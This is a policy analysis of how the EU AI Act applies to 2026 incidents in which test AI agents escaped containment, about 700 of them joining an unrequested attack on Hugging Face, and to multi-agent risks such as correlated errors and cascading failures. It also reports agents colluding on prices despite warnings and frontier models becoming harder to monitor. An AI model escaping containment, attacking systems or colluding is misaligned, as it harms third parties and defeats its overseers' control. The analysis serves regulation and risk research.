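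The panel then contributed questions to the requests, which clearly reflect its concerns. The companies had to list every time a model had breached containment, including any breaches unknown outside the company. They also had to say whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices. By late November the Commission had asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to Uuk, who cites the news outlet Rapporteur.

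| When | Recipients | What the AI Office asked about |
|---|---|---|
| 24 August | More than 30 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Security, external evaluation, monitoring of use and copyright; for models with systemic risk, also the Article 55 duties |
| October | OpenAI and Anthropic | Details of the summer's break-ins and whether they hit organisations in the EU |
| Reported in November | OpenAI and Anthropic | All breaches of containment, effects in the EU, changes in safety practices, and whether new models are harder to monitor |

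The October and November questions overlap, and the Commission has not published either set, so some of them may belong to the same request.

Companies that fully answer the question about all breaches could reveal incidents that the Commission would then investigate, but leaving any out could bring a fine for misleading the Commission, even if those incidents turned out to be outside the Act. A company could object that the Commission has no right to ask about exempt research, but it would be safer to raise that objection openly than to give an incomplete answer.

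The Office updated the panel on these enforcement actions on 23 November.

### Formal proceedings in preparation

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Stanciuc's summary of the report (*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026), people familiar with the matter expect the proceedings to open in December, or possibly in January. Officially, the Commission has only requested information, and a spokesperson told Bloomberg that it was "currently assessing" the replies.

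Opening proceedings would not mean that either company had broken the law, but the Commission cannot impose a fine without taking this step.

The Commission took four months to go from gaining a power to preparing a first case, which is not obviously slow. It needed the answers before it could decide what to allege, and American authorities have moved at a similar pace. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, sent demands for documents to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, according to an Axios report cited by Bot Mutiny. But AI companies release new models every few weeks, so they may have replaced July's models several times before a case about them reaches a decision.

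### The case against applying the Act

Article 2(6), one of the AI Act's two research exemptions, covers AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It might protect a university laboratory, but a company testing a model it intends to sell would struggle to show that research is its only purpose.

The more relevant provision is Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a model or system is placed on the market or put into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". In his view, its drafters never imagined agents escaping during a test.

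The definitions support him. Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so such a model is not a general-purpose AI model under the Act. Huxiu adds that a company becomes a provider by placing a model on the market. Until it does, the duties to test the model, secure it and report serious incidents arguably apply to no one.

An agent's escape also does not seem to count as putting it into service, which means supplying a system for first use for its intended purpose. OpenAI did not supply anything to Hugging Face. Scannell calls it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a maker has put an escaping agent into service.

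Timing is a further problem, because both break-ins became public before the Commission gained its power to fine model providers. EU law generally forbids imposing a penalty that did not exist when the conduct took place. The Commission could avoid this objection by showing that a failure had continued into August, for example because the company had still not corrected its risk assessment.

### The case for applying it

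An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Office will not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. On this view, the Act is enforceable in the Hugging Face case because the company operates worldwide and the break-in affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

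The comparison explains why a regulator would want this power, but it is weaker as a reading of the law, because Article 2(8) does not make the exemption depend on whether a test causes harm. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* warns that the boundary between the laboratory and the real world is often blurred. Even so, an escape fits poorly into this category. Under the Act, real-world testing is a temporary, deliberate test of an AI system outside the laboratory, done to gather data and check that the system complies with the rules, whereas an agent that breaks into another company is doing something its testers had not planned.

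*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that researchers can lose the research exemptions if they publish their models on platforms such as GitHub or Hugging Face, even as part of ordinary scientific work. The exemptions are therefore narrower than many researchers assume. But uploading a model to Hugging Face makes it available to others, while an agent's attack on the site does not.

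In an interview quoted in The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026), Virkkunen argued more broadly that the Act "covers the whole life cycle of these models". Article 55 gives her some support, because it requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the development of a model with systemic risk, as well as from its release and use. The word "development" would have little effect if everything before release were exempt.

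The two articles can be reconciled if the life cycle of a model already on the market includes the work its provider still does on it. The Commission's guidelines take this approach. Under them, a model's life cycle begins with its large pre-training run, the long first stage in which it learns from huge amounts of data, and anything the provider later develops from that run counts as the same model.

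Suppose a company finishes a pre-training run in January and starts selling a model based on it in March. In July, a more capable version developed from the same run escapes during a test. Under the guidelines, the escaped version is part of a model that is already on the market, so Article 55 applies. If the July version had instead come from a new pre-training run started in April, and the company had released nothing from that run, it would be a new model and the exemption would probably cover it.

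The case could therefore depend on whether each model was on the EU market when the incidents happened. Euronews reports that neither was, but Stan's description of Sol as OpenAI's flagship suggests a product rather than a prototype. If OpenAI was already offering Sol in the EU, the exemption for work before release could hardly cover it, though it might still cover the other model. The Office can establish this by asking for release dates and training records.

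### A narrower case

The Commission may be able to act without winning the argument about testing. People familiar with its plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That approach still relies on a duty that applies before release, but the Commission could also treat the break-ins as evidence about models that OpenAI and Anthropic already sell.

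Both companies have signed the Code of Practice, which commits them to assessing the risk of losing control of their models. If an agent escapes because its maker underestimated what it could do, the Commission can reasonably ask whether the company has also underestimated its released models, which millions of people use. The breach would then be the poor assessment of a released model, and the escape would only be evidence of it.

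The drawback of this approach is that the Commission would have to connect the failure in the test to a particular released model, and OpenAI could reply that its products have stricter safeguards than its test models. OpenAI's report would support that reply, since Huxiu notes that the company had reduced the safeguards for the test. The Commission could check the reply by evaluating the released models, which it can do however the dispute over Article 2(8) is resolved.

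The disagreement matters less for requests for information, because how a company contains its test models is relevant to how well it manages risk in general. The dispute becomes serious once the Commission wants to fine a company for the escape itself. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can then settle what the exemption means, which may take years.

A ruling for the companies would mean that the Act gave the least coverage to versions of a model that have the fewest safeguards and have not been fully tested. Under a very broad ruling for the Commission, a start-up or research group might have to treat every experiment with a large model as a regulated activity. The life-cycle reading avoids the worst of both problems, but it gives a company that wants to escape supervision a reason to delay releasing a new model.

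### Is the law good enough?

On 9 October, the day of the panel's special meeting, Virkkunen said Europe was "well equipped" to deal with rogue agents. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that she also urged companies that day to release their newest models only after successful safety tests. She could only urge them, because the Office does not approve releases.

Whether her confidence is justified depends partly on the disputed exemption. If Scannell is right, the Act did not cover the summer's most serious incidents while they were happening, even if it deals well with released models. Virkkunen also accepts that Europe cannot solve the problem alone. In November she told the Financial Times that such incidents are often international and likely to recur, and that the EU was raising the issue in the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

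Three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, want the Commission to go further under existing law. Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, and researchers including Stuart Russell support their open letter to the European Council, which brings together the EU's heads of state and government. According to Uuk's summary, the organisations argue that systemic risk rose sharply in 2026, when the latest models gained dangerous cyberattack abilities and some systems attacked European computer networks.

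The signatories ask the EU to follow its requests for information with the full range of measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They want it to build the capacity to check providers' claims about their computing power and test results, since the strictest duties depend on the companies' own declarations. They also ask the EU to support an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada has proposed.

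The second request seems the most urgent. The Office learned about the break-ins because OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed them, and it is now asking the same companies how many others there were. It could compare their answers with logs or victims' reports, but someone would have to do that work. Until then, the Commission would also find it hard to justify using the full range of measures. If it ordered a company to withdraw a model based on an unverified answer, it could easily lose in court.

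### Who does the work

The Office grew from about 125 staff in late 2025 to 145 by July 2026, but only about a quarter of them work on the risks that led to the autumn's requests. Stan counts 36 people in the unit that evaluates models, close to Soares's figure for the AI safety team.

That growth amounts to about 20 people in roughly eight months. At that pace, the safety team would need about two years to reach the 100 people that the Code's chairs asked for, even if every new post went to that team.

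The August requests went to more than 30 recipients, so the team had roughly one safety specialist for each set of answers, before any model testing or case preparation. The Office's compliance staff can do much of the legal work, and panel members can help with technical questions. Mätzler notes that the Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and evaluation. Even so, two formal cases against companies with large legal departments would occupy many of the people who are supposed to monitor the next release.

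Hiring is difficult partly because of pay. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models but cannot issue fines, has advertised research posts at about £65,000 to £145,000 a year. The highest base pay that Gardhouse and colleagues give for the AI Office's senior technical staff is worth roughly £80,000. The gap in take-home pay is smaller, because EU staff pay a special EU tax instead of national income tax on their salaries, and many receive allowances for living abroad. A specialist can still earn considerably more in London, and more again at an AI company, but the Office's power to demand a model's weights and question its maker may be a strong reason to choose Brussels, if the Office goes on to use it.

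## What can go wrong between agents that tests of one model would miss?

In its first requests, the AI Office asked each company about its own practices, and the evaluations that the AI Act requires examine one model at a time. Some failures appear only when agents act together. Agents built on the same model can all make the same mistake or spread one agent's mistake through messages and shared tools. Sellers' agents can keep prices high without an agreement between the sellers. Agents that react to one another can magnify a small disturbance until it does real damage. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and simulations, with only a few observed cases.

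### The same mistake a hundred times

Suppose 100 retailers use agents to estimate how many boxes of gloves they will sell next week. If the agents' errors are unrelated, the high and low estimates largely cancel out, and wholesalers receive orders for about the right number of boxes in total. But if all the agents run on the same model, they may all overestimate at once.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. Let s² be the variance of each agent's error, which measures how widely the error scatters, and let r be the correlation between any two agents' errors. When r is 0 the errors are unrelated, and when r is 1 they move together perfectly. Adding up n errors gives n variances of s² and n(n − 1) cross terms of r·s². Averaging divides the total by n²:

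variance of the average error = s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If each agent's error has variance s² and any two agents' errors have correlation r, the variance of the average error across 100 agents is 0.01s² when r is 0 and 0.307s² when r is 0.3, about 31 times as much. At 0.3, the errors of 100 agents cancel out only about as well as those of three independent agents. Adding 900 more agents lowers the variance only to 0.301s², and no number of agents can bring it below r·s².

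Testing one agent measures the variance of its errors, s², but not the correlation between different agents' errors, r. Agents in two ecosystems could all get the same test score, yet the variance of their combined error could be 31 times as large in one ecosystem as in the other. Testing agents individually is still useful because halving each agent's typical error cuts the variance of the average error to a quarter, whatever r is. But estimating r requires giving several agents the same tasks and comparing their mistakes.

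*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) did this with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and measured error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. At 0.78, the variance for 100 agents would be 0.78s², so very little error would cancel out. These figures probably overstate how alike the models are, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on the same set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Using models from different companies may therefore protect less against shared mistakes as models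 improve.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model to pick a quarter of the applicants for interview. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews. If the employers' choices had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.3 per cent.

The same is true of rare disasters. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove that a flaw in a shared model leaves a minimum level of risk that adding agents cannot reduce. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a flaw causes every agent to lose its owner €100. The expected loss is €1 per agent, but the average loss per agent in the worst 5 per cent of cases is €20, whether there are a hundred agents or a million. Nagaraj and Lee, who work in the US Federal Reserve System but write in a personal capacity, stress that their own numbers are illustrative.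 Their result is theoretical, and nobody has yet calibrated it to agents in use.

### How one mistake travels

Agents often build on other agents' output. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models how a single false statement can spread this way, as later agents adopt it from the material they receive until most of the group accepts it and continues to do so. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says that agents can also pick up errors from shared memory and document stores, and that repetition makes a claim look better supported. Whether the error grows or fades depends partly on which agents communicate with which.

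An agent moderating a group discussion may not stop the majority's view from prevailing. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) simulated 15 risks of group behaviour. In its group discussions, the majority could prevail even when the moderating agent had initially disagreed.

Nagaraj and Lee use a threshold from the mathematics of epidemics. They multiply the average number of connections per agent by the probability that a fault passes along a connection. If the result is below 1, the fault dies out, but if it is above 1, the fault can reach a large part of the network.

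In one of their examples, technical connections such as shared tools and passwords contribute 0.8. A compromised agent can also ask other agents to do something harmful and make the request look authorised, which contributes 0.4. An engineer who checked only the technical connections would consider the network safe, but the total is 1.2. By their equation, an outbreak that took hold would reach about 31 per cent of the agents.

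Dividing the network into isolated segments limits the damage if it also stops messages between them. It works less well against an attacker who can start in several segments at once. These results assume randomly connected networks, but real ones may have a few tools that almost everybody uses.

### Collusion and price wars

Competition law forbids sellers from agreeing on prices, but agents can arrive at high prices without an agreement. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents set prices repeatedly in a simulated market. Two agents that aimed for long-term profit settled on prices about 22 per cent above the competitive level. Neither agent had to break a rule or communicate with the other, so a test of one seller's agent could easily miss the problem.

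The effect was fragile. It fell to 10 per cent when one agent pursued only short-term profit, and to 7 per cent when one had less data about its competitor's prices. It was 36 per cent with three patient sellers, but only 3 per cent with five. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one barely reduced it, because the smaller one followed the larger one's lead.

Telling agents not to collude may not be enough either. Huang and colleagues found that agents in a simulated market sometimes kept colluding despite warnings when collusion was profitable and nothing in the market prevented it.

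Other simulations produced the opposite problem. In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), sellers' agents undercut one another until they were selling below cost. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that markets of agents reached the competitive price less reliably than markets of people. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market from Microsoft, buyers' agents favoured the first proposal they received so strongly that responding quickly gave sellers 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did. This rewards sellers for rushing, which leaves less time to notice a mistake.

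### Loops that nobody designed

In a bank run, each withdrawal weakens the bank and gives the remaining depositors more reason to leave. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, simulated one with 15 depositor agents, which could not communicate and saw the bank's condition one round late. The bank could survive if enough of them stayed. It failed in 77 per cent of simulation runs across seven models, although nobody had told any agent to destabilise it. In a similar simulation with eight lenders and one borrower, 83 per cent of runs failed.

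Letting depositors form coalitions, whose members committed to leaving their money in the bank, cut the failure rate to 26 per cent. The same models did much better under different rules, which a test of the model alone would not reveal.

Fu and colleagues deliberately chose conditions in which either outcome was possible, so the 77 per cent does not estimate how often real banks would fail. The software also drew each agent's action at random, using the probability of withdrawing that the agent had reported. If 15 depositors each report 5 per cent, there is a 54 per cent chance that at least one withdraws in that round, even though all of them strongly prefer to stay.

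The closest experiments to the purchasing case use the Beer Game, a classic exercise in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each order from the next company up the chain. Deliveries take time, so a player who runs short may order too much and overstate demand to its supplier. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) replaced the players with agents and found that the variance of orders rose by 74 to 82 per cent along the chain. Sharing information about stocks and unfilled orders reduced it.

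In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) repeated a supply chain game with the same customer demand each time. The agents' orders still differed between runs, and the differences grew up the chain and over time. A simple budget limit helped by preventing panic orders.

Sharing data steadied the supply chain in these experiments, but Keppo and colleagues found that sellers colluded more when each could see the other's prices. A supervisor would therefore have to consider who receives the data and what they could do with it.

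A loop can also form without a shared model. Nagaraj and Lee show that agents on entirely different models can fail together if they copy one another more under stress. If each agent passes on half of the others' average behaviour, a shock has twice the effect. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that greater copying under stress is a conjecture, and that no experiment has tested whether real agents do this.

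Electricity markets could have similar problems. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, describes a smart grid in which trading agents follow one another or settle on high prices. Differences between the agents can also make the market chaotic, so variety does not guarantee stability. In the study's second scenario, on social welfare, interacting agents could end up scoring citizens even though nobody built a scoring system. These scenarios are based on reasoning and contain no measurements, so they help in deciding what to look for but not in judging how likely it is.

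Ordinary trading software has already produced a loop of this kind. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, high-speed trading programs bought from a large sell order and then kept reselling to one another. Nearly $1 trillion of market value disappeared within minutes before prices recovered. According to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), the participants behaved correctly given their inputs and amplified a shock that none of them had caused alone.

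### The purchasing case, step by step

The purchasing example combines several of these mechanisms. Most of the buying agents run on company A's model. Two competing wholesalers use the selling agent that start-up B built on company C's model, and all the agents call company D's stock-and-price tool. All the figures are invented.

| Time | What happens | Why nobody sees the failure coming |
|---|---|---|
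| 8.00 | A data transfer fails, and D's tool records the missing figure as zero. The first wholesaler seems to have no gloves, but it has 20,000 boxes. | The tool answers every call promptly. D knows how many callers it has, but not what they will do with the figure. |
| 8.05 | In several countries, 300 buying agents cancel orders for 50 boxes each and reorder from the second wholesaler, which has 6,000 boxes. | Each retailer sees one sensible change to one order. A may notice extra traffic, but not that the agents are all reacting to one reading. |
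| 8.10 | The second wholesaler's selling agent reads the same zero, infers a shortage and raises the price. The buying agents take this as confirmation and increase their orders to 60 boxes each, or 18,000 in total. | B sees its agent respond to demand as intended. C sees nothing, because its model runs on B's servers. |
| 8.20 | A hospital places its routine order. The selling agent has promised all 6,000 boxes to retailers and turns the hospital down. | To the hospital, this looks like an ordinary shortage. |
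| 8.30 | D corrects the figure. The buying agents cancel again and return to the first wholesaler, which is cheaper. | The tool is right again, so D's checks find nothing wrong. |

By then, the second wholesaler's staff have packed the gloves for retailers and missed the day's hospital delivery. The hospital waits two days. Other hospitals that buy from the same wholesaler have the same problem, and each complains about one late order.

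Better work by individual companies would have helped. D could have marked the figure as missing instead of recording it as zero. A could have tested whether its model flags a stock level that drops from 20,000 to zero overnight. But neither company would have learned that 300 agents were about to order 15,000 boxes from a wholesaler that had 6,000.

Running every agent on a different company's model would not have solved the problem either. The false zero made all the buyers wrong in the same way at the same moment, so r would still have been close to 1. A supervisor who recorded only which models the agents used would have missed their dependence on D.

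*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) explains why such gaps are common. Model developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use the models, while customers know their own business but not those weaknesses. Companies may keep what they know confidential, and some risks arise only when their technologies are combined and appear only in use. Working out afterwards which company was responsible is a separate problem.

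### How much has happened outside simulations?

A sceptic can object that most harm from agents so far traces back to one system or one operator, and this is true of the most serious incidents of 2026. In the Hugging Face break-in, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found one another on a message board, and about 700 joined the attack, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Nobody had asked the agents to do this, but OpenAI ran them all, so better testing and containment at that one company might have prevented it.

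Agents can also be steadier than the people they replace. In the Beer Game, Jiang and colleagues found that agents' orders were much less erratic than those of human players, and Long and colleagues' best set-up cut costs by up to 80 per cent compared with teams of students. That set-up relied on a central coordinator that shared data along the supply chain, which competing companies might not accept. Nagaraj and Lee cite a 2025 experiment by Hansen and Lee in which language models copied others less than financial professionals had. The models copied others more when they were instructed to maximise profit, as a company might well instruct them to do.

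Agents may also work mainly under human supervision in the near term, as Gong (2026) expects for finance in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*. A buyer who had to approve each cancellation might have phoned the wholesaler and learned that the gloves were there. But Reed and colleagues warn that people can come to approve an AI's suggestions without properly checking them. And if 300 buyers had each approved one reasonable cancellation, they would have caused the same shortage.

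The lack of known failures involving several companies is weak evidence that they do not happen. Such a failure could look like many unrelated late deliveries, and no authority collects the records that would connect them. But a failure in a simulation does not show that such failures are common, especially when the designers chose conditions that made failure likely.

The evidence is strong enough to justify finding out which agents depend on the same models and tools, and testing some of them together. Nagaraj and Lee go further and recommend limiting dependence on any single model before problems occur, because monitoring cannot undo irreversible harm. That argument is reasonable where a failure could kill people. But a general limit could force companies to use worse models, and without data from real deployments nobody can tell whether it would remove more risk than it added.

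## Does the AI Act reach an ecosystem built from many companies' models and tools?

In the purchasing case, the AI Act applies in full to company A, lightly to company C, and hardly at all to start-up B, the retailers and the wholesalers. It does not apply to company D, whose false stock figure started the trouble. Lawyers could still argue that A must address how hundreds of agents built on its model behave together, and the scientific panel could raise the matter with the AI Office. But the Act does not require anyone to examine the whole loop of orders and cancellations.

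### The law applied to each company

Company A's model is in the top tier, so A must test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, and secure it, under the AI Office's supervision. A cannot avoid these duties by selling the model only inside a finished buying agent, because Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114* extends them to models embedded in a system or product. It is still unclear whether A has to do anything about a mistake that a much weaker model would also make.

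In the earlier example, Company C's smaller model took 4 × 10^24 operations to train. The European Commission's *Learn more about guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* treats a language model as general-purpose above 10^23 operations, so C's model qualifies, but it is at less than half the threshold for the top tier. The AI Office therefore supervises C too, but only for the basic duties on documents and copyright, some of which do not apply to models released under an open-source licence. C does not have to test how its model handles orders or assess any systemic risk.

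A developer outside the EU may have even fewer obligations. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, if C expressly excludes its model from use in the EU and B still builds it into a product for the EU market, B becomes the model's provider. An exclusion in C's licence could therefore make a start-up responsible for documenting training it had no part in.

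A national authority supervises B's selling agent, and the rules that apply to the agent depend almost entirely on whether it is high-risk. A system can be high-risk because of its link to a product covered by EU safety law, or because its intended use falls within one of eight areas in Annex III, which include education and the administration of justice but not selling gloves to shops.

A hospital's lawyer might also argue that the agent is a "safety component" because patients suffer if it fails, but this argument would probably not succeed. The amended definition in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text does include components whose failure endangers health. However, the agent would have to be a component of a regulated product or of critical infrastructure such as the electricity supply, and a wholesaler's sales desk is neither. A recital in the European Parliament and Council of the EU's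 *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds that systems intended solely for service efficiency or automation have no safety function.

That leaves B with two light duties. It must support its staff's understanding of AI and follow the transparency rules if the agent deals with people or generates content. If the agent only trades with other agents, B has no duty to tell them what it is. Having so few duties is normal under the Act. When the European Commission prepared its proposal, it estimated that 85 per cent of AI systems would face no requirements.

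The retailers and wholesalers are deployers, and national authorities supervise them too. A retailer that built its own buying agent is also a provider, because the Act treats supplying a system for one's own use as putting it into service. The Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to monitor them, keep their logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee them, but it does not impose these duties for an agent that buys gloves.

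A national authority could still investigate B's agent. Article 79 requires it to evaluate any AI system that it has sufficient reason to think endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, and a hospital without gloves might be sufficient reason. However, the authority then checks whether the system complies with the Act, which imposes almost no requirements on B's agent. Article 82 allows an authority to order changes to a dangerous system that complies with the Act, but only if the system is high-risk.

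### Why a general assistant might have stricter duties

The result could differ if the retailers used a general office assistant to buy their gloves. Gardhouse and colleagues describe draft Commission guidelines from May 2026 under which a general-purpose AI system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer is not enough if the provider's other material suggests that such uses are feasible. An assistant that could also rank job applicants might therefore be high-risk even if the retailers used it only to order gloves.

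Its provider would then have useful duties, once the postponed rules apply. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to be as resilient as possible to errors in its environment, particularly those arising from its interaction with people or other systems. A zero in a stock database is such an error. The definition of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" also includes misuse resulting from interaction with other AI systems.

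So the legislators did consider systems that affect one another, but they put the relevant duties in the part of the Act on high-risk systems. A dedicated buying agent could send the same orders as the assistant, with the same effect on the hospital, and neither duty would apply. The distinction makes sense for hiring, where the use itself creates the danger, but much less sense here, where the danger comes from how many agents read the same figure.

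### Company D and the status of tools

Under Article 3, an AI system must *infer* from its input how to generate an output. D's tool looks up a number and returns it, so it is ordinary software. D is neither a model provider nor a system provider, and no authority supervises it under the Act.

If D used machine learning to forecast next week's stock, the tool would probably become an AI system and D its provider. But the tool would not be high-risk, so D would have only the same light duties as B and could still record missing figures as zero.

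Gardhouse and colleagues consider tool makers perhaps the most difficult part of what they call the many-hands problem. When several companies contribute to an agent's actions, each has some of the control and knowledge, and none can see or answer for the whole risk. Tools are central to what agents can do, yet tool makers are often outside the Act's main categories.

Reed and colleagues suggest allocating responsibility according to each company's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. By these criteria, D would be among the most responsible. It supplied the false figure and could have prevented the episode by marking the figure as missing. It did not know what the agents would do with a zero, which would count in its favour, but it knew that many customers relied on the tool. The Act, however, gives the most duties to A, which could have made its model less likely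 to rely on the figure but could not have corrected it.

There is a reasonable case for leaving D outside the AI Act. If the Act covered every database that an agent might consult, it would cover weather services, timetables and most of the web. A narrower rule could apply only to tools that a very large number of agents depend on, but someone would first have to count the agents that depend on each tool.

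### Article 25(4) and contracts with suppliers

The Act reaches tool suppliers indirectly through contracts. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for it. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act.

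Suppose a hospital reconfigures a general agent to decide which emergency patients to treat first, using D's tool to check what supplies are left. Emergency triage is a high-risk use, so by changing the agent's purpose the hospital becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25(1). The agent's original provider must cooperate with the hospital unless it had clearly ruled out such a change. The hospital and D would need a written agreement, which could require D to mark missing figures, announce outages and keep a record of corrections. Those terms would have stopped the false zero.

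In the purchasing case itself, the article does nothing, because neither the buying nor the selling agents are high-risk. It also has several weaknesses where it does apply:

- It exempts tools that a supplier offers to the public under a free and open-source licence, although an agent can depend on a free tool as heavily as on a paid one.
- The AI Office may publish model terms for these contracts, but nobody has to use them.
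- The fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover is for "providers and operators". The Act's definition of an operator covers providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. A company that only supplies a database is none of these, so a court might conclude that D could break the article without risking the fine.

To sign a written agreement, the provider must also know its suppliers in advance. Reed and colleagues describe agents that choose how to reach a goal, call tools and use other AI systems as assistants. If an agent finds a new price service at 8.05 and uses it at 8.06, there is no time to draft an agreement. A provider could limit its agent to approved tools, but the agent would then lose some of the flexibility that customers pay for.

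Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that voluntary terms can produce the information sharing and technical cooperation that agents need. Even if 300 retailers each had a perfect contract with D, each retailer would know only about its own. D would know how many customers it had, but would still have no duty to tell a supervisor.

### When changing a model makes a company its provider

B could have more duties if it altered C's model so much that B counted as the provider of a new model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the change must make a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines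 published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

For C's model, a third of 4 × 10^24 is about 1.3 × 10^24 operations. Suppose that the model has 70 billion parameters and that B trains it further on a billion tokens of old orders and customer messages. At six operations per parameter for each token, B uses:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^9 = 4.2 × 10^20 operations

That is about 0.01 per cent of the original training. B would need roughly 3,200 times as much to reach a third, which would take more than 3 trillion tokens, and no wholesaler's archive contains that many. This calculation supports the statement in the European Commission's *General FAQ* that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

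If B could not be expected to know or estimate how much computation C had used, the guidelines substitute a third of the general threshold. For a model outside the top tier, that is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 operations. B would still be below it by a factor of about 80. But this fallback is 40 times lower than the real figure for C's model, so a developer that keeps its training compute secret makes it easier for its customers to become providers.

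Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that even a company that crossed the compute threshold would have duties only for its modification. Even if B used the full 1.3 × 10^24 operations, the total would be 5.3 × 10^24, still below the higher threshold for models with systemic risk. B would have to document its changes but not assess systemic risk.

The rule suits its main purpose of sparing thousands of small firms from regulation as model developers, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous an agent is. B turned a model that writes text into an agent that sells goods by writing instructions and connecting the model to an order system and a stock tool. None of that requires training, so B could give its agent authority over every order in the warehouse without using any computation that counts towards the one-third threshold. The threshold is only indicative, and the Commission could find a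 significant change below it. But the Commission would still have to show that B had changed the model itself, not just what the model was connected to.

### The case that the Act reaches far enough

A lawyer who wanted the AI Office to take up the purchasing case would start with the definition of systemic risk, which covers risks that can spread "at scale across the value chain". The case fits that description well because it involves one model, 300 retailers and several countries. The model's reach is also relevant, since Recital 111, in the text on Mishcon de Reya's website, treats a significant impact on the internal market due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities.

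The best support for applying the Act to such an ecosystem is in its preamble. According to the European Commission's *Recital 110*, a model's autonomy and its access to tools influence systemic risk. The recital refers to disruptions of critical sectors and to "the effects of interaction and tool use". The last risk it lists is a chain reaction that could affect an entire city, field of activity or community. A wave of cancellations that leaves hospitals without gloves is a chain reaction in the ordinary sense.

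The criteria for designating models in Annex XIII support the same conclusion, since they include a model's autonomy and the tools it can use. So does the Code of Practice, which lists collusion and coordination failures among the possible sources of risk. Every provider of a top-tier model therefore has to consider foreseeable interactions. If each did so thoroughly, their assessments might together cover a large part of the ecosystem, and the AI Office, which can read all of them, could combine them.

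EU courts also interpret laws in light of their purpose. The Act aims to protect health and safety against the harmful effects of AI systems, so a judge might hesitate to adopt a reading under which no one was responsible for a foreseeable failure of hospital supplies.

Some of this support is weaker than it looks. A recital can help interpret an article but cannot add a duty to it. Recital 110's example of interaction and tool use is a single model that can control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure. It does not mention agents from different companies misleading one another. The Act's value chain also runs from a model down to its users. The retailers are in A's chain and the wholesalers are in C's, but the trouble passed between the two chains and through D, which is in neither.

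### The case that it stops short

The main obstacle is that a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. On a strict reading, this excludes any risk that weaker software also poses. A simple program that cancels an order when stock reaches zero would have done the same thing A's model did at 8.05, and ordinary trading programs caused the Flash Crash. A could assess the purchasing failure, find that it was not specific to high-impact capabilities, and end the assessment there.

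On a looser reading, a risk is specific to these capabilities if they are the reason it exists on a large scale. Retailers let agents cancel and reorder without asking because the best models are now good enough to trust with the job, and they would not have given a weaker model the same freedom. This reading fits recital 110 better, but it stretches the meaning of "specific", since people have also trusted simple programs with important jobs. A court could adopt either reading. The strict reading seems somewhat more natural for A's failure to question the zero, and the looser one for failures that involve long planning or negotiation between agents, which simple programs cannot do.

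The argument does not apply to C's model unless the Commission designates it. It does not apply to B and D because they do not provide models. Without that designation, even the broadest definition would place duties on only one of the four companies.

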